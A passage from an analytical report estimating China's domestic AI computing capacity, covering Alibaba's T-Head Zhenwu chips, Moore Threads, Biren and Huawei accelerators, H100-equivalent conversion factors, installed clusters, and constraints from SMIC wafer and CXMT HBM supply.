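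So the 20-gigawatt plan depends on more than T-Head, contrary to some commentary. T-Head's chips can replace Nvidia's in a Chinese data centre, but a law that limits what Alibaba does overseas is a separate obstacle. The growth forecast is more clearly tied to T-Head, because Wu linked the 2028 recovery to the supply of domestic chips.

Companies like to announce new chips but have little reason to volunteer that growth will slow, so the forecast is some of the best evidence about T-Head's future volume. If Alibaba expected T-Head to replace all the foreign chips it is losing in 2027, it could forecast faster growth, because the market is so short of computing power. Wu evidently expects T-Head's output to rise a lot but still fall short of what Alibaba could sell.

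#### A larger share of a smaller supply

Wu also said that T-Head would soon supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips, but reports differ on when. 陈's report says 2027 and later, while Yicai Global writes "after 2027". The difference is a full year of Alibaba's purchases, so it affects any forecast of Chinese-made compute in 2027.

T-Head's share of the accelerators Alibaba adds can rise without T-Head making more chips. Suppose Alibaba adds 500,000 accelerators in a year and 300,000 of them are T-Head's, a share of 60 percent. If Alibaba then loses access to 150,000 foreign chips, the same 300,000 T-Head chips make up 86 percent of the total.

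T-Head's best chips will go first to training Alibaba's own models and those of a few close partners. For inference, Alibaba plans to buy other Chinese designers' chips as well. It is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, presumably mostly the M890 or older chips, since the V900 is not yet in mass production. Wu expects T-Head's chips to be fully able to support the largest-scale training by the first quarter of 2027. *阿里财报会释放对国产芯片信心，阿里云2030年目标保持不变* (陈, 2026), a Yicai report, also includes his prediction that most training by Alibaba, its partners and its customers will depend entirely on domestic chips as production expands in 2027 and 2028.

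Alibaba's spending should show whether this is happening. Capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, 60 percent more than a year earlier but about 25 percent less than in the previous quarter. 钛媒体 reports that Wu expects the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as T-Head's supply increases. Yicai Global reports instead that Alibaba is already moving past its period of heaviest investment. The later peak is more convincing because Alibaba does not expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028.

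### New capital and a planned listing

In June 2026 T-Head raised its registered capital, the sum its owner commits to put into the company, from 300 million to 1 billion yuan. Cao notes that this was the first increase since early 2023, when T-Head raised the figure from 10 million yuan.

The extra 700 million yuan is little evidence about production. It is 1.4 percent of Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter, and a wholly owned subsidiary can get money from its parent in other ways. The increase is more useful as a sign that Alibaba was preparing T-Head for outside investors.

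In March Wu said only that a share listing for T-Head was possible and had no timetable. By 10 November Yicai had reported a plan to list T-Head separately while keeping it as an Alibaba subsidiary, and by 20 November T-Head had filed a confidential application with regulators. Baidu's Kunlunxin took the same route in Hong Kong, filing on 1 January 2026.

A confidential filing keeps the draft prospectus out of public view at first. Once T-Head publishes it, the prospectus should show several years of revenue, how much comes from accelerators, and how much Alibaba pays, and it may include unit sales. It would probably settle more questions about T-Head than all of Wu's statements so far. Until then, the planned listing gives Alibaba another reason to choose flattering figures.

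### When the designer is also the customer

Biren and Moore Threads have to sell every chip to other companies. A cloud company usually tests a new accelerator for months, adapts its software, places a small order and sees how the chips perform before ordering more. Meanwhile, the chip designer has to pay for wafers and memory without knowing how many cards it will sell. Moore Threads already holds more than 1.3 billion yuan of inventory.

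Alibaba can decide how many chips to order before the design is finished, and pay for them from its cloud budget. Its engineers can adapt the Qwen models to the chip's weaknesses and give it only the jobs it does well. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), Alibaba calls this "co-design" between T-Head, the cloud and its models, and hopes it will reduce the cost of inference. Outside customers do not have to buy the chips, and many do not need to know about them, since a company that pays for answers from Qwen has no particular reason to care which processor produced them.

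Alibaba's budget is also large enough that a small shift in spending could greatly increase T-Head's sales. At an annual rate of 10 billion yuan, those sales would be about 5 billion yuan over six months. Alibaba's capital spending from April to September 2026 was 118 billion yuan. If it moved another 10 percent of that to T-Head chips at 37,700 yuan each, it could buy about 313,000 more in six months, over twice what IDC counted for the first half of the year. The same 10 percent is nearly seven times Moore Threads' first-half revenue.

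Newer chips will cost more and need servers around them, so the real number would be lower. Output also depends on manufacturing capacity. T-Head had money and demand in early 2026, yet its shipments did not grow. It may have been short of manufacturing capacity, or it may have been phasing out the 810E while it prepared the M890. In the second case, the total computing power it shipped could have grown even though the number of chips did not.

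The arrangement that makes it easier for T-Head to expand also keeps its sales to Alibaba's cloud out of the group accounts, just as Kunlunxin's sales to Baidu are left out of Baidu's. Since the June quarter, T-Head and the cloud have shared a reporting division, so these sales no longer have to be reported as transactions between divisions either.

Alibaba also decides what counts as a shipment. It might count a chip when it leaves the assembly plant, when it reaches an Alibaba warehouse or when it is first used in a server, and months can pass between the first and the last. When a chipmaker sells to an outside buyer, accounting rules and the buyer's own interests somewhat limit its choice of definition.

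## Rated and measured performance

Converting T-Head's 470,000 chips into computing power requires the speed of each chip, which is hard to find. Press coverage of the Zhenwu 810E gives its memory size and link speed but not its peak arithmetic speed. Moore Threads' product page compares the S5000 with unnamed "international flagship products" instead of stating its peak speed.

In the table, speeds are peak dense rates in trillions of operations per second, and memory bandwidth and link speed are in gigabytes per second. M marks a maker's figure, T a third party's figure and I an inferred figure. FP8 and INT8 are 8-bit number formats. FP8 can represent very large and very small numbers, which suits training, while INT8 uses whole numbers and mainly suits inference.

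| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | 8-bit format | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 M | 1,979 M | FP8, INT8 | 80 GB M | 3,350 M | 900 M |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 M | 296 M | FP8, INT8 | 96 GB M | 4,000 M | 900 M |
| Huawei 910B | 256–376 T | 512–752 I | INT8 | 64 GB T | 1,600 T | 392 T |
| Huawei 910C | 752 T | 1,504 I | INT8 | 128 GB T | 3,200 T | 540 T |
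| Zhenwu 810E | 120–200 I | 240–400 I | INT8 | 96 GB M | 2,400 I | 700 M |
| Zhenwu M890 | 300–600 I | 600–1,200 I | FP8 | 144 GB M | – | 800 M |
| Zhenwu V900 | 900–1,800 I | 1,800–3,600 I | FP8 | 216 GB M | – | 1,200 M |
| Moore Threads S4000 | 100 M | 200 M | INT8 | 48 GB M | 768 M | 240 T |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 500 I | 1,000 T | FP8 | 80 GB T | – | – |
| Biren BR104P | 300 T | 600 I | – | 32 GB T | – | – |

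Sources disagree even about the speed of Huawei's 910B. Epoch AI lists it at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *昇腾 910B*, a page on the anonymous specifications site EvoKernel, lists 320 trillion, and *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) gives about 256 trillion. Much of the difference is probably due to Huawei selling the chip in several versions. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes Huawei's two-die Ascend 910 as supporting INT8 but not FP8, so the table doubles the 16-bit speeds to get the 8-bit ones.

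The BR104P stands in for the BR106 and BR166, two of Biren's current products, because they lack reliable public specifications. The better-known BR100 would be a worse substitute. Epoch AI lists it at 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than an H100, but notes that Biren never made it in large quantities because export controls cut off the company's supply of TSMC wafers.

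### Filling in the missing speeds

The best clue to the 810E's speed is in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), in which the Ling Team at the payments company Ant Group listed five unnamed accelerators it had used to train language models. One has 96 GB of memory, a 16-bit peak of 120 trillion operations per second and no FP8 mode. The 810E also has 96 GB, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026). So does the H20, but it supports FP8 and closely matches a different chip on Ant's list.

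Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* and Peddie's *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative* both put the newer M890 at 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Wccftech also reports Alibaba's claim that the M890 is three times as fast as the previous generation, which gives a second estimate of the 810E's peak, 200 trillion.

However, Wccftech also says the M890 is comparable to Nvidia's A100 and three times as fast as the H20. The A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second for dense calculations, but its advertised sparse peak is 624 trillion. Three times the H20's peak is 444 trillion. The 600 trillion figure for the M890 may therefore be a sparse peak. If so, the M890's dense peak would be about 300 trillion and the 810E's about 100 trillion, which is closer to Ant's figure of 120 trillion. The lower end of the range is more likely for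 both chips.

Estimates of the V900's speed are more speculative. If T-Head's claimed threefold gain over the M890 compares the two chips in the same number format, a V900 is equivalent to 0.9 to 1.8 H100e. If T-Head compared the V900's fastest 4-bit mode with a slower mode on the M890, the true gain is smaller. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026) confirms the V900's memory and link speed from T-Head's specification sheet.

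*Moore Threads adapts MTT S5000 GPU*, an anonymous summary, gives the S5000's dense peak as 1,000 trillion operations per second without naming the number format. This is almost certainly the 8-bit speed. If it were the 16-bit speed, the chip's total processing performance would be 16,000, slightly more than the H200's 15,832, but according to a Bernstein report cited by the South China Morning Post, the H200 surpassed every Chinese AI chip on the market. Moore Threads' *MTT S5000* also advertises 74 percent of the training performance of "leading international flagship products", which would be an odd figure to advertise if the chip were faster than the H100.

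### Checking the conversion factors

ChinaTalk does not list a specification for each chip, but multiplying its H100e per chip by the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second gives the chip's implied 8-bit speed.

| Chip | ChinaTalk's factor | Implied 8-bit peak | Factor from specifications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei 910C | 0.77 | 1,519 | 0.76 |
| Huawei 910B | 0.34 | 666 | 0.26–0.38 |
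| Alibaba (T-Head) | 0.15 | 297 | 0.12–0.20 for the 810E |
| Moore Threads | 0.15 | 297 | 0.10 for the S4000, 0.51 for the S5000 |
| Biren | 0.19 | 380 | 0.30 for the BR104P |

The factor for Huawei's 910C is within 1 percent of the chip's specification, and the factor for the 910B falls between the competing figures. But the choice between those figures changes the estimate for 600,000 chips by 73,000 H100e, about as much as ChinaTalk's total for Alibaba.

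T-Head's factor is exactly 0.15, almost the same as the H20's, and ChinaTalk probably took it from that chip. *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (TechNode, 2026) reports that industry insiders consider the 810E comparable to the H20. The factor seems roughly right for the 810E, but perhaps a little high. It would be much too high for old inference chips and too low for the M890.

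Applying the wrong chip model's H100e conversion factor can cause a larger error than uncertainty about any one chip. Peddie writes that T-Head has 560,000 M890s "out the door". ChinaTechNews cites a Bloomberg report that attributes the same number to the whole Zhenwu family. That is far more plausible, because T-Head had shipped only 470,000 AI chips of all kinds three months before it introduced the M890. The 560,000 chips would come to about 340,000 H100e if all were M890s at the reported speed, but to 84,000 at ChinaTalk's factor for T-Head.

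Moore Threads' factor of 0.15 H100e does not match any of its main AI products. It is 50 percent too high for an S4000 and less than a third of the right value for an S5000. The older S3000 is weaker still, at 57.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor unveils cutting-edge new AI GPUs*, or 0.03 H100e. The factor would be reasonable as an average for a mix of about one S5000 to seven S4000s. That mix could describe sales up to mid-2025, but the factor is probably too low for sales in 2026.

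The next table shows how ChinaTalk's results would change if each factor were 50 percent too high or too low.

| Chip | Change in H100e | Share of Chinese-made compute | Share of China's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei 910C | ±249,000 | 28% | 8.9% |
| Huawei 910B | ±101,000 | 11% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | ±35,000 | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Moore Threads | ±1,900 | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| Biren | ±1,200 | 0.1% | 0.04% |

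A 50 percent error in the H100e conversion factor for Biren or Moore Threads would not noticeably change the total, but Moore Threads' factor could be off by much more. Its revenue in the year to June 2026 could account for roughly 43,000 chips, which would equal about 6,500 H100e at ChinaTalk's factor, or 22,000 if they were all S5000s.

The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that an S5000 costs the same as Cambricon's Siyuan 590 while delivering twice the computing power. If buyers paid both companies the same price per H100e, an S5000 would cost about 115,000 yuan. Moore Threads' revenue for the first half of 2026 would then represent sales of about 15,000 S5000s instead of nearly 30,000.

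### When memory sets the speed

The H20 has an advantage in inference because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. If these take up 30 GB, an H20 with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second can read them 133 times a second, an H100 112 times and an S4000 26 times. The H20 would then be faster than the H100 for a single user.

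| Chip | Arithmetic relative to an H100 | Memory bandwidth relative to an H100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Huawei 910C | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Huawei 910B | 0.26–0.38 | 0.48 |
| Zhenwu 810E | 0.12–0.20 | 0.72 |
| Moore Threads S4000 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The 810E's bandwidth in this table is a rough inference. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba's brand new AI chip exposed* (2025) reports that the chip uses HBM2e, the same generation of memory as Nvidia's A800 and one generation behind the H20's. The A100, which is closely related to the A800, has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 2,000 GB per second. At the same bandwidth per gigabyte, the 810E's 96 GB would provide 2,400 GB per second.

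If that is right, T-Head looks much more important by memory bandwidth than by computing power. With 470,000 chips like the 810E, it would have more total bandwidth than Huawei's 600,000 910Bs, even though the 910Bs have nearly three times as much computing power in ChinaTalk's count. Compared with all of Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs, T-Head's share would be 10 percent of their combined computing power but 37 percent of their combined bandwidth.

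Ranking chips by bandwidth is also biased, because it ignores arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed matters on a busy server, which can use each read of the parameters for many users at once. It also determines how quickly a chip processes a long prompt before it starts to answer. Moore Threads says the S5000 processes 16,000-token prompts 2.5 times as fast as an unnamed international flagship chip. That chip is most likely the H20, which has less than a third of the S5000's arithmetic speed.

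Memory size also determines how many chips a model needs. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 GB at 16 bits, which would fill the memory of 14 810Es. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* say the 16-bit version can run slowly on a single 810E server because it leaves too little memory for users' conversations. Alibaba Cloud recommends a version with 8-bit parameters, which takes up half the space. That recommendation also supports counting the 810E at its INT8 speed.

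Link speed is easy to confuse with memory bandwidth because makers give both in gigabytes per second. The M890's 800 GB per second is the speed between chips, as the blogger manishklach points out, and public coverage did not give its memory bandwidth. Links matter most when a model is spread across many chips. The comparison shown on state television in 2025 favoured the 810E partly because its links ran at 700 GB per second, against 400 for the A800. But the A800 is about 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so headlines that the 810E had overtaken it were true only of memory and links.

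### How fast the chips run in practice

Chips run below their peak speed when they have to wait for data or for other chips. Developers measure this loss with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of peak speed used for arithmetic the model requires.

Moore Threads claims that the S5000 reaches an MFU of more than 60 percent for Llama3-70B, more than 40 percent for a DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters, and 51 percent for the video model Wan2.1 on 16 chips. H100 clusters commonly reach about 40 percent on large models. The S5000's MFU may be higher because the chip is slower and therefore easier to keep supplied with data. Moore Threads could also have trained in FP8 but calculated MFU from the chip's 16-bit peak, which would inflate the percentage.

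The claims are at least consistent with each other. An S5000 at 60 percent of its rated 500 trillion performs about 300 trillion useful operations per second. An H100 at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 396 trillion, so the S5000 would be 76 percent as fast, close to the 74 percent Moore Threads advertises. If buyers could match these results, the S5000 would do more training work than its factor of 0.51 suggests. But all the figures come from Moore Threads, which chose which models to publish results for.

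Moore Threads tested inference on 48 S5000s using software from SiliconFlow, a company that hosts AI models. Two servers processed prompts and four generated answers. Moore Threads reports that each chip processing prompts handled at least 4,000 tokens per second, and each chip generating answers produced at least 1,000.

#### Biren in a mixed cluster

Evidence on Biren comes from researchers outside the company. Meng and colleagues, two of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, trained Llama models on clusters that combined several vendors' chips. They did not name the Chinese chips they tested, but one matches the specifications they list for Biren's BR104P and another matches those for Huawei's 910B.

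In training the small model Llama 2-7B, the chip that appears to be Biren's reached 70 trillion operations per second, or 23 percent of its peak. The apparent 910B reached 86 trillion, or 34 percent. The apparent Biren chip was therefore slower in practice, although its rated peak is 17 percent higher. However, the paper also lists the apparent Biren chip's effective training speed as 1.9 times that of the apparent 910B, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

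A larger test used 20 chips, four of them A100s. The other 16 came from two unnamed vendors and had 32 GB of memory each, like the BR104P. One type had 77 percent of the A100's measured computing power and the other had 36 percent. If either was the BR104P, it was well below the 96 percent in its specification. These results correspond to 0.24 and 0.11 H100e, assuming that an A100 and an H100 reach similar shares of their peak speeds. ChinaTalk's 0.19 is between these results, so it may describe Biren's real speed better than the 0.30 from the specification.

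Slow connections between chips may have contributed. The links within a group of four Chinese chips carried 17 GB per second, compared with 240 GB per second between the A100s. A chip that performs well alone can still lose much of its speed in a cluster with such slow links.

#### Huawei and Ant

The 910C's practical speed is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, and takes this to mean 60 percent of the H100's theoretical peak, or 593 trillion operations per second. But SemiAnalysis's tests found that an H100 reaches only 700 to 750 trillion in practice. If DeepSeek compared two measured speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 trillion. Its practical factor would then be 0.60 instead of 0.76, and ChinaTalk's total for the 910C would fall by more than 100,000 H100e.

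Ant's training costs allow a rough estimate of the performance of the chip that may be the 810E. Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, uses 28.8 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a trillion tokens require 1.73 × 10²³ operations. The Ling Team puts the cost of this training at 6.35 million yuan on its fastest chip, which matches an H100 in speed and memory size. At 27.5 yuan an hour, that buys 231,000 chip-hours, so each chip averages 208 trillion operations per second, only 21 percent of its peak.

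The cost on cheaper hardware was 5.08 million yuan, but the Ling Team describes that hardware only as a lower-specification system. If it used the 96 GB chip without FP8, at 4.5 yuan an hour, each chip performed about 43 trillion operations per second. That is 35 percent of the chip's peak and 20 percent of the faster chip's actual speed, although its rated peak is only 12 percent of the faster chip's. If it used the chip that resembles a 910B, at 7 yuan an hour, each chip performed 66 trillion operations per second, only 18 percent of its peak. The 810E may therefore perform better in training than expected from its specification, but only if Ant's cheaper system was built mainly from it.

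### Which models developers have trained on them

Developers rarely document their training chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. For more than 40 percent of them, there was no indication of what hardware the developers had used. Among well-known laboratories, only Zhipu AI had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Evidence that Alibaba trains on T-Head's chips came from press reports.

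The audit is weak evidence that developers avoid T-Head or Biren, because its published list of Chinese vendors to search for omits both, though it includes Moore Threads. Older data suggest limited use of Chinese chips in general. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024. Of these models, the first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024.

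If Ant's unnamed chip is the 810E, Ling-Plus may be the best-documented large model trained partly on T-Head's chips. Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens using all five types of accelerator. The Ling Team listed the types in order of availability, and the likely 810E came second, ahead of the chips that match the A100 and H20. If that identification is right, the 810E was in substantial use by March 2025, ten months before it appeared on T-Head's website.

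On Qwen, TechNode reports only that T-Head "deeply optimised" the 810E for training and inference. *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Jessie Wu, 2026) adds that M890 systems "support" Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, two models with more than 2 trillion parameters. "Support" probably means that the chips can run the finished models.

Moore Threads has a more detailed example in MusaCoder, a pair of models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters that write low-level code for GPUs. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned the models on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning to reward code that compiled, gave correct answers and ran fast. The work shows that the chips can handle several kinds of training, but all of it was post-training, which improves an existing model and usually needs much less computing power than building one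 from scratch.

Hygon's chips have the clearest record in this group. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator on 224 Hygon K100 accelerators in 56 servers and gives the chip's specifications. Each K100 has a 16-bit peak of 196 trillion operations per second, or about 0.20 H100e at 8 bits, slightly above ChinaTalk's average of 0.17 for Hygon. The cluster is therefore equivalent to only about 44 H100s. Even for a cluster this small, the developers needed Hygon-specific software changes and help from engineers at the server maker Sugon.

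### Installed clusters

Companies have announced much larger installations than the one behind JuZhou. The H100e figures below use the specifications above.

| Installation | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Alibaba Cloud clusters | More than 10,000 810Es each | 1,200–2,000 for each 10,000 chips | In use |
| Moore Threads' first Kuae cluster | 1,000 S4000s | 100 | Announced by the company |
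| Moore Threads' S5000 cluster | About 10,000 | 5,000 | In service |
| JD Cloud and Moore Threads | 100,000 GPUs | 50,000 if all are S5000s | Planned |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads can now scale to 10,000 processors* reports an upgrade that allowed customers to connect 10,000 S4000s. The table leaves this out because the article does not show that anyone bought that many. Together, 10,000 S4000s would equal only about 1,000 H100e.

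On 16 September 2025, state television showed T-Head's 810E chip in a report on China Unicom's data centre in Qinghai. The report gave an early public look at the chip's specifications and showed that a state-owned telecoms company was interested in it. The number of T-Head cards at the site is unconfirmed, so they cannot be counted in a national estimate. Global Times likewise reports S5000 installations in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou without giving their sizes.

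Known sites can set a minimum for the number of chips a company has delivered, but they are a poor basis for estimating the rest. Companies publicise their largest and most successful installations, while ordinary customers may never announce theirs. If an analyst multiplies the chips at a well-known site by an assumed number of similar sites, the result depends mostly on that assumption. Adding up every announcement could also count some chips twice, since a chip designer and its customer may both announce the same cluster.

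Confirmed clusters are more useful for checking shipment estimates for small companies than for large ones. An Alibaba cluster of 10,000 chips is about 2 percent of the 470,000 that T-Head had shipped by February. A Moore Threads cluster of that size is 40 percent of the 25,000 chips ChinaTalk counts up to mid-2025, and about 15 percent of the 67,000 implied by its revenue since 2023 at Cambricon's prices. A few more confirmed S5000 clusters could show that the revenue method undercounts Moore Threads' chips, while dozens of confirmed Alibaba sites might still fit within T-Head's existing total.

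The largest plan shows why installation dates matter. Global Times reported in September that JD Cloud and Moore Threads were teaming up to build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (Zhang, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*, 2026). At Cambricon's 2025 price, that many chips would cost 5.9 billion yuan, more than three times Moore Threads' revenue for the first half of 2026. If the companies fill the cluster with S5000s, it would have over 13 times the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to all the chips Moore Threads had sold by mid-2025.

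## Whether more designers mean more chips

JD Cloud's planned cluster would need 100,000 dies from a foundry and memory for each. If both are scarce, Moore Threads can get them only by taking supply from another Chinese designer, so China's total computing power barely changes.

The best argument for leaving the smaller designers out of a national estimate is that the estimate may already include their chips. If an analyst calculates how many Huawei chips could be made with all the HBM available in China, the total covers every chip that uses this memory, whoever designed it, so Alibaba's chips are counted as Huawei's.

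### Dividing a fixed supply of memory

The 2026 forecast that left out Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads treats Chinese-made memory in this way. It assigns all the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, to Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each 910C needs eight stacks, and the forecaster assumed that 70 percent of chips survive packaging:

- 7 million stacks ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 612,500 chips, or 466,000 H100e
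- 2 million stacks ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 175,000 chips, or 133,000 H100e

If other designers take a quarter of the 7 million stacks, Huawei's output falls to 459,000 chips, or 349,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes the same split for CXMT's output in 2026, with 75 percent going to Huawei and the rest to companies such as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. The split's effect on the national total depends on how much computing power the other designers get from each stack.

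Memory sizes roughly indicate how many stacks each chip uses. HBM2e stacks usually hold 16 GB, so the Zhenwu 810E's 96 GB would take six. According to Peddie, the M890 has 144 GB of the newer HBM3, which would be six stacks of 24 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU Firm Biren Plans IPO to Better Compete Against Nvidia* reports that Biren's BR104 has a memory connection 2,048 bits wide. One stack uses 1,024 bits, so the BR104 has two. The figure for Moore Threads' S5000 assumes that its 80 GB is HBM in 16 GB stacks.

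| Chip made with a quarter of the stacks | Stacks per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per stack | National total (H100e) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei 910C (no sharing) | 8 | 0.76 | 0.095 | 466,000 | – |
| Zhenwu 810E | 6 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 380,000 | −18% |
| Zhenwu M890, low estimate | 6 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 410,000 | −12% |
| Zhenwu M890, high estimate | 6 | 0.61 | 0.102 | 474,000 | +2% |
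| Moore Threads S5000 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.102 | 474,000 | +2% |
| Biren BR104P | 2 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 533,000 | +14% |

If the quarter goes to 810Es, China ends up with 8 percent more chips but 18 percent less computing power, so an estimate of this kind that left out Alibaba would overstate the total. Leaving out Biren would understate it if Biren's chips are rated by the BR104P's specification, but would make no difference at ChinaTalk's lower rating of 0.19 H100e.

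The loss from making 810Es also applies only to arithmetic speed. If the estimate for the 810E is right, the 910C and 810E both get about 400 GB per second of bandwidth from each memory stack, so it would matter little which designer got the memory for work limited by memory bandwidth.

### Who makes the dies

The argument only works if the designers share suppliers, and they increasingly do. In Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, an executive at a Chinese chip designer says that Chinese designers have all turned to domestic manufacturers, whereas TSMC or Samsung used to be the default.

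| Designer | Maker of current dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | SMIC, with stocks of older TSMC dies | HBM, and slower memory in the Ascend 950PR |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | An unnamed Chinese company | HBM2e in the 810E, HBM3 in the M890 |
| Cambricon | SMIC | HBM |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | Probably SMIC | Not confirmed |
| MetaX | Probably SMIC for newer chips | Not confirmed |
| Moore Threads | Chinese foundry, name not confirmed | Probably graphics memory in the S4000 and HBM in the S5000 |
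| Biren | Probably SMIC | HBM2e in the BR104 and BR100 |

In August 2025, Reuters' *Alibaba Develops New AI Inference Chip* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Alibaba was testing a chip made by a Chinese company, and that TSMC had made an earlier one. The new chip may not be the 810E. If Ant's unnamed training chip was the 810E, the 810E was already in wide use by March 2025, so the chip being tested in August could have been the M890. In that case, the 810E's foundry is unknown.

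The answer affects several hundred thousand chips. Any that TSMC or Samsung made for T-Head used no SMIC wafers, and neither did many of the roughly 161,000 AI chips that T-Head seems to have shipped before 2025. Dies from foreign foundries add to China's supply, although the finished chips may still have used memory that Huawei wanted.

After losing access to TSMC in 2023, Biren developed simpler products, the BR106 and its variants. SMIC most likely makes them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted Chinese AI GPU champ Biren preps for IPO at $2.19B valuation*. In *Biren bets on China's AI silicon independence*, Peddie writes that Biren now works only with domestic foundries, packaging companies and memory suppliers. The memory claim is hard to believe for chips sold in 2025, when CXMT made very little HBM. Biren may have bought imported stacks from a Chinese supplier.

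### SMIC's capacity

Estimates of China's capacity for advanced dies differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at the 7-nanometre generation or better by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei Asia's sources put the whole country's output below 20,000 wafers, presumably also per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Output can be well below capacity while chipmakers set up new machines, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

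Even the lower figure is large compared with the supply of memory. A 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer has room for about 80 dies. If 30 percent work, one wafer provides 24 good dies, enough for 12 chips. At that rate, 5,000 wafers a month would be enough for 720,000 chips a year, which is more chips than 7 million memory stacks could supply. If only 15 percent worked, the wafers would still be enough for 360,000 chips, twice as many as 2 million stacks could supply.

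SemiAnalysis reached the same conclusion in September 2025. It estimated that SMIC could make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei would lack the memory to finish them. But Nikkei Asia describes advanced wafer capacity as a key bottleneck. Both could be right if SMIC's yields are very low or if phone processors use most of its advanced lines. Phone processors are smaller, so more of them come out without defects, and SMIC has had good commercial reasons to prefer them.

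Nikkei Asia reports that China's central and local governments help decide how much foundry capacity each chip designer gets. Huawei receives the most support, followed by Cambricon, T-Head and the server maker Sugon, and then by others such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Biren is not on this list, though Nikkei's sources may simply not have mentioned it. Official allocation fits the shared-supply argument, because a larger share for T-Head has to come from another designer unless capacity grows. Similarly, Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that any increase for Cambricon at SMIC would force the foundry to rebalance its commitments to other important customers.

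China's two largest foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong, have little spare capacity. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the latest quarter reported by August 2026, and Hua Hong used 102.8 percent, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). But most of that capacity is for older kinds of chip, so these rates are only indirect evidence about capacity for AI dies.

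New plants would let one designer make more chips with less loss to the others. In August 2025 TrendForce relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, and that three plants dedicated to Huawei's chips would start up by the end of that year. Together, the three plants could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Huawei would then need less from SMIC, which could give more capacity to Cambricon, MetaX and Biren.

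Biren may also get its own supplier. Huali, a foundry in the Hua Hong group, planned capacity for a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to *China's No. 2 Chipmaker to Begin Producing 7-Nanometer AI Chips*. domain-b's *China's No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance* lists Biren among the companies reportedly considering it. Even a small line would be more than enough for a company of Biren's size. If Huali processed 3,000 wafers a month and only one large die in 20 worked, it would produce 144,000 good dies a year, while Biren's revenue suggests that it sold about 38,000 chips in the year to June 2026. But Biren cannot ship those dies as HBM-based accelerators unless it also finds the memory.

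### How much HBM China makes

CXMT was barely making HBM when 2026 began. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and expects 30,000 by the end of 2026. CXMT's filings support the low starting point, since about 99 percent of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary computer and phone memory.

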